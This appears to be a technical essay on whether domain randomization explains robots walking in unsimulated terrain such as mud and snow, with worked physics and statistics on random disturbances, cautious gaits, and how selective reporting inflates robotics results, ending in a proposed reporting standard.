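| The hardware or the task is forgiving | Almost any working controller copes |

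In 2017 Peng and colleagues favored adaptation as the explanation, writing that randomized training makes policies "capable of adapting to very different dynamics". Later experiments give more support to stand-ins and soft joints, though few of those experiments took place in mud, snow or sand.

### Mud and a push at the same joint

Suppose that a robot swings a leg forward through mud, which holds the foot back with a force of 20 newtons acting 0.2 m below the knee. The knee's PD loop has a stiffness $k_p$ of 40 newton-metres per radian. If we ignore the leg's weight and acceleration, the knee stops short of its target by

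$$e=\frac{F\,r}{k_p}=\frac{20\times 0.2}{40}=0.1\ \text{radian}$$

where $F$ is the force and $r$ its distance from the joint. Now suppose that the ground is rigid and the training program pushes the shin backward with 40 newtons, 0.1 m below the knee. The torque is again 4 newton-metres and the error again 0.1 radian. A policy that sees only the knee angle can't tell the mud from the push, so it makes the same correction in both cases.

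The mud and the push could be distinguished by readings from the hip. If the leg is straight and the hip is 0.2 m above the knee, the mud exerts 8 newton-metres about the hip and the push exerts 12. A simulated push of 20 newtons on the foot would match the mud's torque at both joints. Random torques at each joint could also match it, but mud also drags the whole robot backward, which the robot's motion sensors may detect.

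Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, put this idea in general form. They rewrite the simulated robot's equation of motion so that a single term contains every effect of the randomized settings:

$$\tau_{\text{request}}+\tau_{\text{extra}}=M_0\,\ddot q+h_0$$

The right side describes the unrandomized simulator. $M_0\,\ddot q$ is the torque needed to accelerate the joints, and $h_0$ combines the effects of joint speed, gravity and contact. On the left, $\tau_{\text{request}}$ is the torque the controller outputs, and $\tau_{\text{extra}}$ is the extra torque equivalent to the changed settings. For example, making the shin heavier has the same effect as keeping its normal weight and adding a suitable torque at each joint. Randomization therefore amounts to adding torques, but only those the simulator's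 formulas can produce.

Mud is no longer equivalent to a push when the force depends on what the robot does. Suppose mud holds a foot with 5 newtons of force per centimetre of depth, so a foot 4 cm deep is held with 20 newtons. When the robot pulls that foot up, each newton of pull adds a newton to the load on the other feet. In mud, unlike on rigid ground, this extra load makes those feet sink. If they sink to 8 cm, the mud will hold each of them back with 40 newtons on its next swing, and the knee will stop 0.2 radian short instead of 0.1.

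Resisting one random push does not make the next one stronger. Pulling harder may work well against a push but still leave the robot stuck in mud. A policy with a memory could in principle detect that errors are growing from step to step, but training on random pushes would not reward it for doing so.

### Robots that walked without randomization

Policies trained without dynamics randomization can withstand considerable disturbances. Xie and colleagues tested theirs by increasing one disturbance at a time and recording the largest at which the Laikago robot kept its balance for more than 10 seconds. The real robot still trotted when they cut the joint stiffness from 40 to 27 newton-metres per radian or delayed its commands by 16 milliseconds. It also walked up a 4° slope and down a 6° one, although training had included no slopes. They tested only one policy per gait on the hardware.

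With the joint stiffness raised to 160, the trotting policy failed on the real robot. The pacing policy, which swings both legs on one side together, failed without its estimate of the body's velocity. Randomizing mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay did not fix either policy. Adding lateral pushes during training did not stop the pacing policy from falling sideways.

Under the PD formula, the stiffer joints produce four times as much torque for the same error. An error in the timing or height of a footstep produces only a small unwanted force when the joints are soft. The robot with stiff joints sometimes kicked a foot backward because the foot had not yet touched down when the policy expected it to be on the ground. In mud, however, the small force from soft joints may not pull a foot free.

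Randomization helped when it addressed an error that mattered. Policies trained without randomization failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. But randomizing everything at once could do harm. For the pacing policy without a velocity estimate, full randomization raised the tolerable delay in simulation from 12 to 38 milliseconds but cut the tolerable payload from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomized settings. The extra delay tolerance was of little use because the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds.

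An accurate model of the motors can also replace some randomization. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, recorded legged robots moving their legs in the air for 20 to 60 seconds at a time and fitted about 49 numbers per robot, including the friction in each joint and the delay in its commands. Policies trained in simulators using these values transferred to three main robots and ten others without randomization of the robots' own properties. They still varied the terrain and ground friction and pushed the simulated robots, so their result does not show that a policy can do without this other randomization.

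In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) replaced a default motor model with one fitted to recorded motion. Over 10 runs, the real robot walked 46% farther on average and its rotational deviation was 75% smaller. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot had significant transfer problems despite randomization until the researchers added a learned motor model.

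Other robots seem to need randomization. *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that policies trained with only part of its randomization always fell within 20 seconds when the researchers moved them to a second simulator. Running leaves less margin for error than the trotting in Xie and colleagues' tests. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) reports that its walking robot needed all of its randomizations, which included joint stiffness, damping, mass and friction. Whether randomization is necessary therefore depends on the robot, the task and the rest of the design.

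### Random forces in place of random settings

A policy may withstand a condition that was never simulated because its training included a different disturbance with similar effects. If so, a simulator shouldn't need realistic variation in mass or friction, because random forces could produce similar errors at the joints. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) tested this in *Crossing the Gap* with 469 trials on a real robot arm, which had to reach a point, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate to slide an object to a target.

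They compared fixed settings, randomized settings, random forces, and random forces combined with sensor noise and delay. The random forces changed at every time step and averaged zero. Each policy made seven attempts at each goal, with three goals for reaching and pushing and one for sliding. For policies without memory, the published rates correspond to these counts:

| Training | Reached the point | Pushed to target | Slid to target | Object fell off plate |
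|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Randomized settings | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Random forces, noise and delay | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Some kind of variation clearly helped in the reaching task, and random forces did at least as well as randomized settings. The gap between 17 and 7 successes in the pushing task is weaker evidence than it appears, because repeated attempts at one goal are not fully independent. A policy that always succeeded at one goal and never at the other two would also score 7 of 21. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse overall. Random forces were also much easier to set up. The researchers chose 7 to 13 force ranges in a few hours, whereas tuning up to 67 simulator settings took several days.

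Memory mostly made the results worse. With randomized settings, a policy with memory succeeded 99% of the time in simulation but reached the point in only 3 of 21 real trials. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the 6-to-8-second episodes were too short for adaptation, or that the networks needed more tuning. Memory can still help, since Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy had done better than their policy without memory on a similar pushing task.

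Legged robots can fall over, unlike an arm bolted to a table, but training them with random pushes can have drawbacks. In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) found that a simulated ANYmal learned to hop on all four feet at once when they applied random forces of more than 5 newtons to its body. The hop resisted disturbances but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot, so they applied random torques to the joints instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* reports that random pushes kept a two-legged robot from learning to jump or stand properly.

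Campanaro and colleagues compared torques that changed at every update of the PD loop with a constant torque offset that lasted a whole episode. Rapidly changing torques largely cancel out. If a loop updates 500 times a second, a swing lasting 0.2 seconds contains 100 updates, and the average of 100 independent random torques is typically a tenth as large as one of them. A constant offset is a much better imitation of a payload, or of mud that holds a foot throughout its swing, because these push in the same direction the whole time. With the stiffness of 80 they used for ANYmal, an offset of 20 newton-metres moves a joint's resting position by 0.25 radian.

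The researchers tested the policies on 50 random staircases in a second simulator for each level of disturbance. Across body masses from 22 to 65 kg, policies trained with the constant offset, either alone or for half of the simulated robots, had an average success rate 53% higher than the policy trained only with rapidly changing torques. The offset policies did about as well as one trained with extensive randomization and a learned motor model. Their training had kept the body's mass fixed at 27 kg, so the torque offset had evidently stood in for extra weight. This is among the clearest evidence that one disturbance in training can stand in for another, although it comes from simulation.

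*Mana* (2026) combines both approaches for a robot hand that works with tools. It calls force-related randomization essential, and its training varies mass and friction and applies random forces to the object, typically 5% to 20% of its weight.

### Springs that the simulator left out

Cha and colleagues tested what happens when a force missing from the simulation depends on the robot's position, as mud's grip on a foot depends on how deep the foot has sunk. They used TOCABI, a 1.8 m tall humanoid weighing about 100 kg, and compared three kinds of training. The first varied friction, masses, joint damping and other settings, and gave the robot random pushes. The second applied random torques, following Campanaro and colleagues. The third added torques from small neural networks, with new random weights for each episode.

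These untrained networks, like OpenAI's random network adversary, converted the robot's current state into a disturbance, so the torque could change with the position of a joint or foot. All three kinds of policy had a memory, so memory can't explain the differences between them.

The researchers then added a simulated spring to every joint, with a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, that pulled the joint back toward its starting position. They commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 metres per second and measured its average speed over three training runs of each kind.

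| Test condition | Randomized settings (m/s) | Random torques (m/s) | Random networks (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Maximum joint damping and friction | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Added joint springs | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The ordering fits the stand-in explanation. Damping resists a joint only while it moves, so no damping value can imitate a spring that pulls on a stationary joint. A constant torque can imitate a spring at one position but not as the joint moves. A random network can produce a torque that varies with position, but in training that torque was limited to 50 newton-metres, which the springs reached 0.2 radian from the starting position. That limit may partly explain why the robot lost more than half its speed.

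The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over randomized settings, because the randomized-settings policies reached only about half the commanded speed even with normal joints. They did better than the random-torque policies in a separate test within the ordinary randomization ranges, where 94% of the robots they controlled succeeded, compared with 82% for random torques and nearly 100% for random networks.

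Cha and colleagues tested three kinds of policy on a real robot: those trained with randomized settings, with random torques, and with random networks. All three kinds walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with randomized settings fell, while some of those trained with random torques and all of those trained with random networks got across. The number of trials is not given, but this is one of the few tests to compare kinds of randomization on a real surface that none of them simulated. The result may not carry over to mud, which holds the foot rather than springing back like a mat.

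A policy only has to tolerate the difference between simulation and reality, and soft joints can make that easier. Xie and colleagues trained policies without randomization, in a single version of the simulator that did not match the real robot exactly, and the policies still walked on the robot. Cha and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that successful transfer through randomization requires the real discrepancy to be among those the randomized simulator can produce.

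### How randomization produces caution

Because training maximizes an average over many simulated worlds, it can favor a gait that is worse in most of them. Suppose a fast gait earns 10 points on firm ground but falls and earns nothing on slippery ground, while a crouched gait earns 8 points on both. If 10% of the simulated worlds are slippery, the fast gait averages 9 points, and training favors it. If wider randomization raises the share to 30%, the fast gait averages 7, and training favors the crouch. At that share, a policy that could recognize the ground from its memory could use each gait where it works best and average 9.4.

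*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such caution can persist even when the real robot exactly matches the simulator's default settings. Xie and colleagues measured this effect in a trotting policy, which reached 1.1 metres per second without randomization and 0.9 with it, both in simulation and on the real robot.

Valassakis and colleagues' sliding task shows how caution can look like robustness. The policy trained with fixed settings let the object fall off the plate in all seven trials. The policy trained with randomized settings never let it fall but also never got it to the target, so it would score perfectly on survival and zero on task completion.

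Dai and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, a robot that walked on its knees after training on very wide ranges. A policy trained on narrow ranges, with payloads of up to 3 kg, also had trouble. When carrying a 15 kg load, it collapsed backward soon after starting and completed 3% of the test segments. On slippery ground it completed 54%. The wide ranges included both test conditions, so the experiment shows how caution arises but not whether it helps in unsimulated conditions.

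ANYmal moved faster in mud than it did under the conventional controller, so caution is a weak explanation for its success there. It did lift its feet high, but that was because its designers had built a 20 cm lift into the gait.

### When the task is forgiving

A surface can look difficult and still be easy to walk on. Naik and colleagues tested three policies on flat ground in their lunar test facility: one trained without any randomization, one trained with varied friction and body properties, and one that also trained on slopes. Over 10 trials each, the three performed about equally well. If the researchers had tested only the randomized policies, a reader might have wrongly credited randomization for their performance.

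On the side slope in the same facility, the unrandomized policy fell nine times and the one trained on slopes never fell. The successful policy had trained on simulated slopes, so that difference doesn't show that randomization helps with unsimulated conditions. The policy trained with varied friction and body properties is more informative because, like the unrandomized policy, it had trained only on flat ground. It crossed the slope in some trials and fell in others. Naik and colleagues conclude that varying other properties helped slightly on the unfamiliar slope, but they don't report how many times this policy fell, so readers can't check how strong the evidence is.

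The hardware can also make a policy's errors less likely to cause a fall. Four-legged robots, for example, are more stable than two-legged ones, so success on one robot is weak evidence that the same training would work on another.

### Which field successes can credit randomization

To credit randomization for a success in mud or snow, researchers need to test a second policy on the same robot in the same place. That policy should be trained without randomization but have the same memory, joint stiffness and motor model. A small comparison can be enough if the effect is large. If the randomized policy succeeded in 9 of 10 crossings and the other in 3 of 10, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 50. Training several copies of each policy would guard against one unusually good or bad training run.

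None of the best-known field successes comes with this comparison.

| Field success | Closest comparison on the real robot | Comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand with a glove and straps | Narrower ranges, on the undisturbed hand | Narrower ranges, with the glove and straps |
| ANYmal in mud and vegetation | A hand-designed controller | Training without random pushes or varied friction |
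| RMA on sand and trails | The same policy without its adaptation module, indoors | Training with fixed settings |
| ANYmal's mountain hike | The earlier blind policy, on steps | Training with accurate maps only |
| LocoFormer with damaged legs | A specialist controller, in a video | The same network trained on one body |
| Digit on trails and the G1 in snow | None in these conditions | Training with fixed friction and payload |
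| Campanaro and colleagues' robots outdoors | None outdoors | Training without random torques |
| Naik and colleagues' robot on sand and grass | None outdoors | Their own unrandomized policy |

Researchers sometimes have good reason to skip the test. The RMA team kept its fixed policy off the real robot to avoid damaging it, and a policy that fails in deep snow can break an expensive humanoid. But Naik and colleagues already had an unrandomized policy that could walk on flat ground, so a trial on level grass or sand would have added little risk.

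A positive result would also require testing each kind of randomization separately. If ANYmal failed in vegetation after training without random pushes, the pushes would explain its success there, and varying its friction or mass might still have contributed nothing. A laboratory preparing a robot for dense undergrowth would then do better to simulate more varied pushes than to widen the range of every randomized parameter.

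## How selective reporting inflates the record

If a robot trained only on rigid ground walks through mud even once, that one success, honestly reported, is enough to disprove the claim that such training always leaves a robot stuck. But a policy that fails 95 times in 100 will eventually succeed once too, so a single success doesn't show that the policy is reliable. It also doesn't show whether randomization, soft joints or shallow mud got the robot across.

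Reported successes are rarely picked at random. Researchers choose which policy to put on the robot, which conditions to try and which attempts to show, and they decide what counts as a failure. Each of these choices can remove failures from the record, even when made in good faith.

### What a chosen clip is worth

Suppose that a policy crosses a mud patch with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. A team makes $n$ attempts and publishes one that worked. The chance that it will have one to publish is

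$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Suppose a clip shows a robot succeeding, and a viewer wants to know whether its policy succeeds 20% or 90% of the time. If the team made ten attempts and showed only a success, the clip is weak evidence. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89% for the worse policy and almost 100% for the better one, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1. A viewer who started with even odds should now give the better policy a 53% chance. If the team had announced a single attempt in advance and the robot had succeeded, the ratio would have been 4.5 to 1 and the chance 82%.

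*Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos* (2020) recommends a simple remedy. A video that shows only successes should indicate how many trials it took to get them, and the team should preserve the rest of the footage. The number matters a great deal. If the first success came on attempt $k$, the ratio in favor of the better policy is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.2}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^{k-1}$$

A success on the first attempt favors the better policy by 4.5 to 1, but if the first success comes on the third attempt, it favors the weaker policy by about 14 to 1. The guide's example of a video that misrepresents a robot's robustness is by its authors' own collaborators.

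Viewers usually can't check for themselves whether a robot video and the behavior it shows are authentic. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) reports a survey experiment on how people react to disclosures attached to such videos. The researchers took all their videos from the Robotics & AI Institute so that they could verify the footage and the robot's behavior. They caution that people may respond differently on a real video platform, where they don't know they're being studied.

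### Choosing the policy and the conditions

Selection can start before filming, when a team chooses which policy to show. Training involves random numbers, so two runs of the same program produce different policies. Suppose a team trains five policies, each of which would cross the mud half the time in the long run, then tries each one ten times and reports the best score. That score will average 6.8 out of 10, although every policy's true average is 5. Ten new attempts with the winning policy would average 5 successes.

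A team may also test successive policies in the same muddy field, adjusting the simulator between tests. The transfer still counts as zero-shot, but the field has influenced the policy through those adjustments, so a different field would be a fairer test.

The starting conditions can matter as much as the policy. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two policies that folded a T-shirt, with five runs from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs, but both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements. If the researchers had used only those three, each policy would have scored 15 out of 15. After someone reorganized the laboratory, they tested the first policy again from four of the arrangements. It failed all eight runs, though it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 from the same four.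 If the reorganization had made no difference, a second session with no successes would have happened by chance only about once in 480 times.

The team may also choose which conditions to show. Suppose the policy that succeeds 20% of the time does equally badly in each of eight conditions, including mud, snow and sand. If the team makes ten attempts in each, the policy has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in five or more conditions. The team can then edit together successes from five of them, and the video will barely distinguish this policy from one that succeeds 90% of the time. If the team had instead named five conditions in advance and made one attempt in each, the weak policy would have passed all five about once in 3,000 times and the strong one 59% of the time. Five successes would then be more than 1,800 times as likely with the strong policy as with the weak one.

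Counting every attempt within a condition doesn't solve this problem, because a policy may work reliably in some conditions and never in others. Suppose a policy works in 30% of the conditions a team might think of. If the team tries 20, it has a 76% chance of finding at least five in which the policy works, and it can truthfully report a perfect record in those five. A policy that works in 90% of conditions would almost certainly allow the same report, so the report favors the 90% policy over the 30% policy by only 1.3 to 1. If the five conditions had been chosen at random in advance, a perfect record would favor the 90% policy by 243 to 1.

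Researchers seldom describe how they picked their conditions. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute does so in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team tested robot arms trained on human demonstrations, including in conditions unlike those in training. In a footnote, the researchers say they first tried many such changes informally and kept those that were easy to set up, "avoiding modes for which a large number of initial conditions would fail". Their reason is sound, since a test that every policy fails can't show which policy is better. They also stress that their relative results matter more than their absolute success rates, which depend on how hard they made the tasks. Those rates would still mislead a reader who took them as a measure of robustness to change in general.

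OpenAI's post about its robot hand does better on selective reporting than on other points. It refers to "all tested perturbations", which, taken literally, means the team left none out.

### Choosing what counts as failure, and what gets published

Observers can watch the same run and disagree about whether it succeeded. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. ANYmal's "zero failure rate" underground likewise depends on whether getting stuck counts as a failure.

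A clip can also make a policy look more successful than it was by ending before the task is over. In another of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' tests, a robot had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One policy flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but completed the task in only 4, so clips that ended after the flip would show no failures.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, describes a more extreme example from simulation. A 94% success rate for handing over an object included episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve a collision and the object passed through the giver's hand. The survey also describes a method whose developers scored it with two sets of thresholds. The choice between them could change the success rate for the same runs by nearly 20 percentage points.

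Laboratories also select results when they decide what to publish. Imagine 20 laboratories that each test a useless change to their training, with ten trials of the new policy and ten of the old. Both policies have a 50% chance of success in each trial. In any one laboratory, the new policy has about a 13% chance of beating the old by at least three successes. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 is 94%. If only laboratories with a gain that large write papers, readers will see an improvement of 30 percentage points or more from a change that does nothing. Surveys of published papers can't measure how often this happens, because the unsuccessful comparisons were never published.

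Researchers can create the same effect within one study by adding trials until the result looks good. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that doing this with an ordinary statistical test is p-hacking, which invalidates the test's error rate. With large samples, someone who tests at the 5% level and tests again after doubling the data will find a false difference about 8% of the time.

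Reporters then shorten whatever is left, as some did when they turned the gloved hand's "multiple" rotations into a solved cube.

### Trial counts in published research

Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 report an experiment on a real robot, and 19 of those never give the number of trials. Some of the 19 may give a number that Abuelsamen missed. Among papers that give a count for each task or condition, the most common count is 10 and the median is 15. About two-thirds of papers from 2025 onward state some kind of trial count, up from three-fifths before, but the counts have not grown since 2024.

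Other reviews of work on robot arms and hands describe much the same habits. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) found that 13 recent papers that follow standard practice typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None gave confidence intervals or compared policies on matched trials. *FailBench* (2026) puts the usual number of trials for comparing policies at 20 to 30. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that papers commonly leave out the starting conditions, the definition of success and any description of the failures.

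These numbers are too small for many of the comparisons researchers want to make. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. The table compares this with other estimates. A matched pair is one run of each policy from the same starting conditions.

| What the trials should establish | Trials needed | Source |
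|---|---|---|
| A failure rate below 14%, if no trial fails | 20 | *Physical AI* |
| One success rate, to within 10 points | About 100 | Abuelsamen |
| A 20-point difference between policies | 57 matched pairs | Abuelsamen |
| A difference between 60% and 70% | About 356 per policy | *Physical AI* |
| A 5-point difference between policies | 600 to 1,500 matched pairs | Arkhangelskiy |

Selective reporting also inflates results more when trials are few, because scores from ten trials vary more than scores from a hundred and leave more lucky results to choose from. The TRI LBM Team ran 50 real trials for each task, policy and condition, and could detect many of the effects it studied only because its samples were larger than usual. It warns of a significant risk that many robotics papers are "measuring statistical noise".

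Large effects take far fewer trials to detect than small ones. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two pancake policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 runs, and calculated an 11% chance that the second was better. With the same percentages and ten times as many runs, that chance would fall almost to zero. But a handful of attempts with each policy is enough to distinguish one that crosses mud nine times in ten from one that always gets stuck, as long as the team reports every attempt.

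### An operator who did not know which policy was running

Tests of walking robots have a further source of bias, because a person often steers the robot. An operator who hopes the new policy will do better can unintentionally guide it around the worst rocks. Rahme, Abraham and colleagues (2020) guarded against this in *Dynamics and Domain Randomized Gait Modulation with Bezier Curves*, which tested a small, inexpensive four-legged robot.

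The policy adjusted a preset walking pattern using only readings of the body's tilt and motion. Training varied the robot's mass, the friction and the shape of uneven ground. The real tests used loose stones up to 6 cm high, about 30% of the robot's standing height. The simulator had no ground that shifted underfoot.

On a 2.2 m track of these stones, the robot ran either the learned policy or the preset pattern alone, chosen at random with equal probability, until each had at least ten trials. It covered 1.93 m on average and completed the track in 60% of trials with the policy, compared with 1.37 m and 14% with the preset pattern. Rahme and colleagues don't give the counts, but 6 of 10 and 2 of 14 would fit. With those counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the policy's favor about one time in 35.

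In a second test, the robot had to descend from a platform of 6 cm stones to flat ground. The operator drove it forward without knowing which controller was running. The robot fell in 3 of 11 descents with the policy and in 9 of 13 with the preset pattern, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 20. An observant operator might have recognized a controller by its gait, and the researchers don't say whether they checked for this. Even so, the procedure is less open to bias than most outdoor demonstrations.

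The paper's abstract says that the researchers compared their method with policies trained without randomization, both in simulation and on the real robot, but the paper's real-robot experiments compare it only with a preset pattern. That pattern used no feedback, so any policy that reacted to the robot's tilt might have beaten it. This comparison therefore doesn't show that randomization was the reason for the policy's success.

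The simulated comparison also shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Over 1,000 trials on varied ground, each lasting up to 500 seconds, the policies gave these results:

| Training | Stayed upright | Stayed upright and walked at least 90 m |
|---|---|---|
| With randomization | 305 | 146 |
| Without randomization | 327 | 26 |

Rahme and colleagues emphasize the last column, where randomization improved the result by a factor of 5.6, and describe this as "improved survivability". But in this experiment, randomization helped the robot go farther without detectably reducing falls. The difference between the two policies' falls, 305 versus 327, is no larger than chance would produce. Someone arguing against randomization could have quoted only the middle column.

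### Letting other people choose the tests

Blinding the operator still leaves the authors in charge of the test conditions. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which other people choose them. A central server picks two policies at random and gives an evaluator only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are and can't favor one. The evaluator arranges the scene and invents the task, which prevents a policy's developers from dropping tasks it fails. The evaluator then runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions and records how far each got and which was better. Evaluators at seven universities made 612 such comparisons.

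In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) expanded the idea to 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, parks and factories, with paid operators. They also tested policies on fixed tasks after extra training. On the G1 humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks, although average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. A promotional video would be unlikely to include this result. *FailBench* reports that another system, ManipulationNet, has a central committee verify every submitted performance.

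These evaluations mainly test how robots handle objects, so they don't yet provide a success rate for walking through mud or snow. Their procedures could also be used for walking tests, but if organizers announce a mud test early, developers can add mud to their simulators, and the test no longer covers an unsimulated condition. Developers should therefore submit the finished policy and its list of training settings first. Someone else can then choose the conditions, announce them along with the number of attempts, and publish every result. A public race also fixes its list of starters, but its organizers usually reveal the course while teams can still change their policies.

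Announcing the list of test conditions in advance prevents researchers from dropping failures afterward, but they can still fill the list with easy conditions that don't represent the places where people will use the robot. Drawing conditions at random from a longer list, or letting a rival laboratory choose some of them, would help.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 real-world trials with two-armed robots controlled by policies trained entirely in simulation. When each kind of randomization was varied separately, varying the table's height and the camera's position helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting. Tabletop trials are much easier to run than walks through snow, but the study shows that researchers can measure what each kind of randomization contributes on real hardware.

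### In defense of demonstrations

Trials on real robots take time and staff, and they often break parts. Abuelsamen proposes a protocol for robot hands, not yet carried out, that would take 942 real runs to compare two policies on three tasks. At a minute per run, that is about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring. Outdoor tests are harder still, because people have to carry the robot back after each attempt and, on snow, each crossing changes the surface.

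Better statistics can reduce the number of trials needed. Snyder and colleagues developed a test that lets researchers check the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without p-hacking. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing methods of this kind. Scoring partial progress helps even more. Abuelsamen cites a later study in which it took 80 trials to establish a difference from successes and failures alone, but 18 with a graded score.

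Simulation can sometimes replace real trials. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of real scenes from video and found an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real scores across seven tasks. But Abuelsamen mentions another policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones. For a condition that hasn't been simulated, such as mud or snow, someone must first build a good model of it.

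Another defense of selective reporting is that demonstrations guide research, and many videos are made for that purpose. Other laboratories can see from a single video of a blind robot crossing a stream that the problem is worth attempting, and they don't need a success rate to begin. But failures guide research too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend describing common and surprising failures because they show where more work is needed and warn people who want to use the policy. A video made only of successes leaves this information out.

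Some researchers already publish much more than highlights. OpenAI released uncut footage of its robot hand. Arkhangelskiy went further and published synchronized video and sensor data for every run in the *PhAIL* benchmark, so anyone can check how each run was scored.

The cost of hardware explains why a team makes ten attempts instead of a hundred, but not why its paper omits the success count, since writing "7 of 10" takes almost no effort. An exploratory demonstration is respectable if the paper calls it one and claims only that the robot succeeded at least once.

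### A reporting standard for unsimulated conditions

Most of the following comes from the guidelines and studies above.

1. **The policy.** State how many policies the team tried on the real robot and how it chose this one. Count only attempts made after that choice.
2. **The conditions.** List every condition tried, including those the team dropped, and mark which ones it named in advance. Give measurements, such as the mud's depth and the robot's speed.
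3. **The simulator.** List the randomized settings and anything in training that might have acted as a stand-in, such as random pushes.
4. **The attempts.** For each condition, give the number of attempts and successes, or the total distance or hours and the number of failures. Number the attempts shown in videos.
5. **Failure.** Write the definition before testing, and count falls, stuck robots and human help separately.
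6. **The cause.** Credit randomization only after testing a policy that differs in nothing else. Alternate the two in random order, and don't tell the operator or the person scoring which is running.

A report that met this standard could be very short. An invented example might read: "The robot walked at 0.4 metres per second through 5 m of mud, 12 cm deep. The randomized policy crossed in 7 of 10 attempts and the unrandomized one in 3 of 10. We ran the attempts in random order, and the operator did not know which policy was running. In all ten failures, the robot got stuck. We also tried knee-deep snow and stopped after two falls." A reader could calculate from this that the randomized policy's true success rate in that mud is probably between 35% and 93%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 7 to 3 about one time in 11, so it would take more trials to show that randomization helped.
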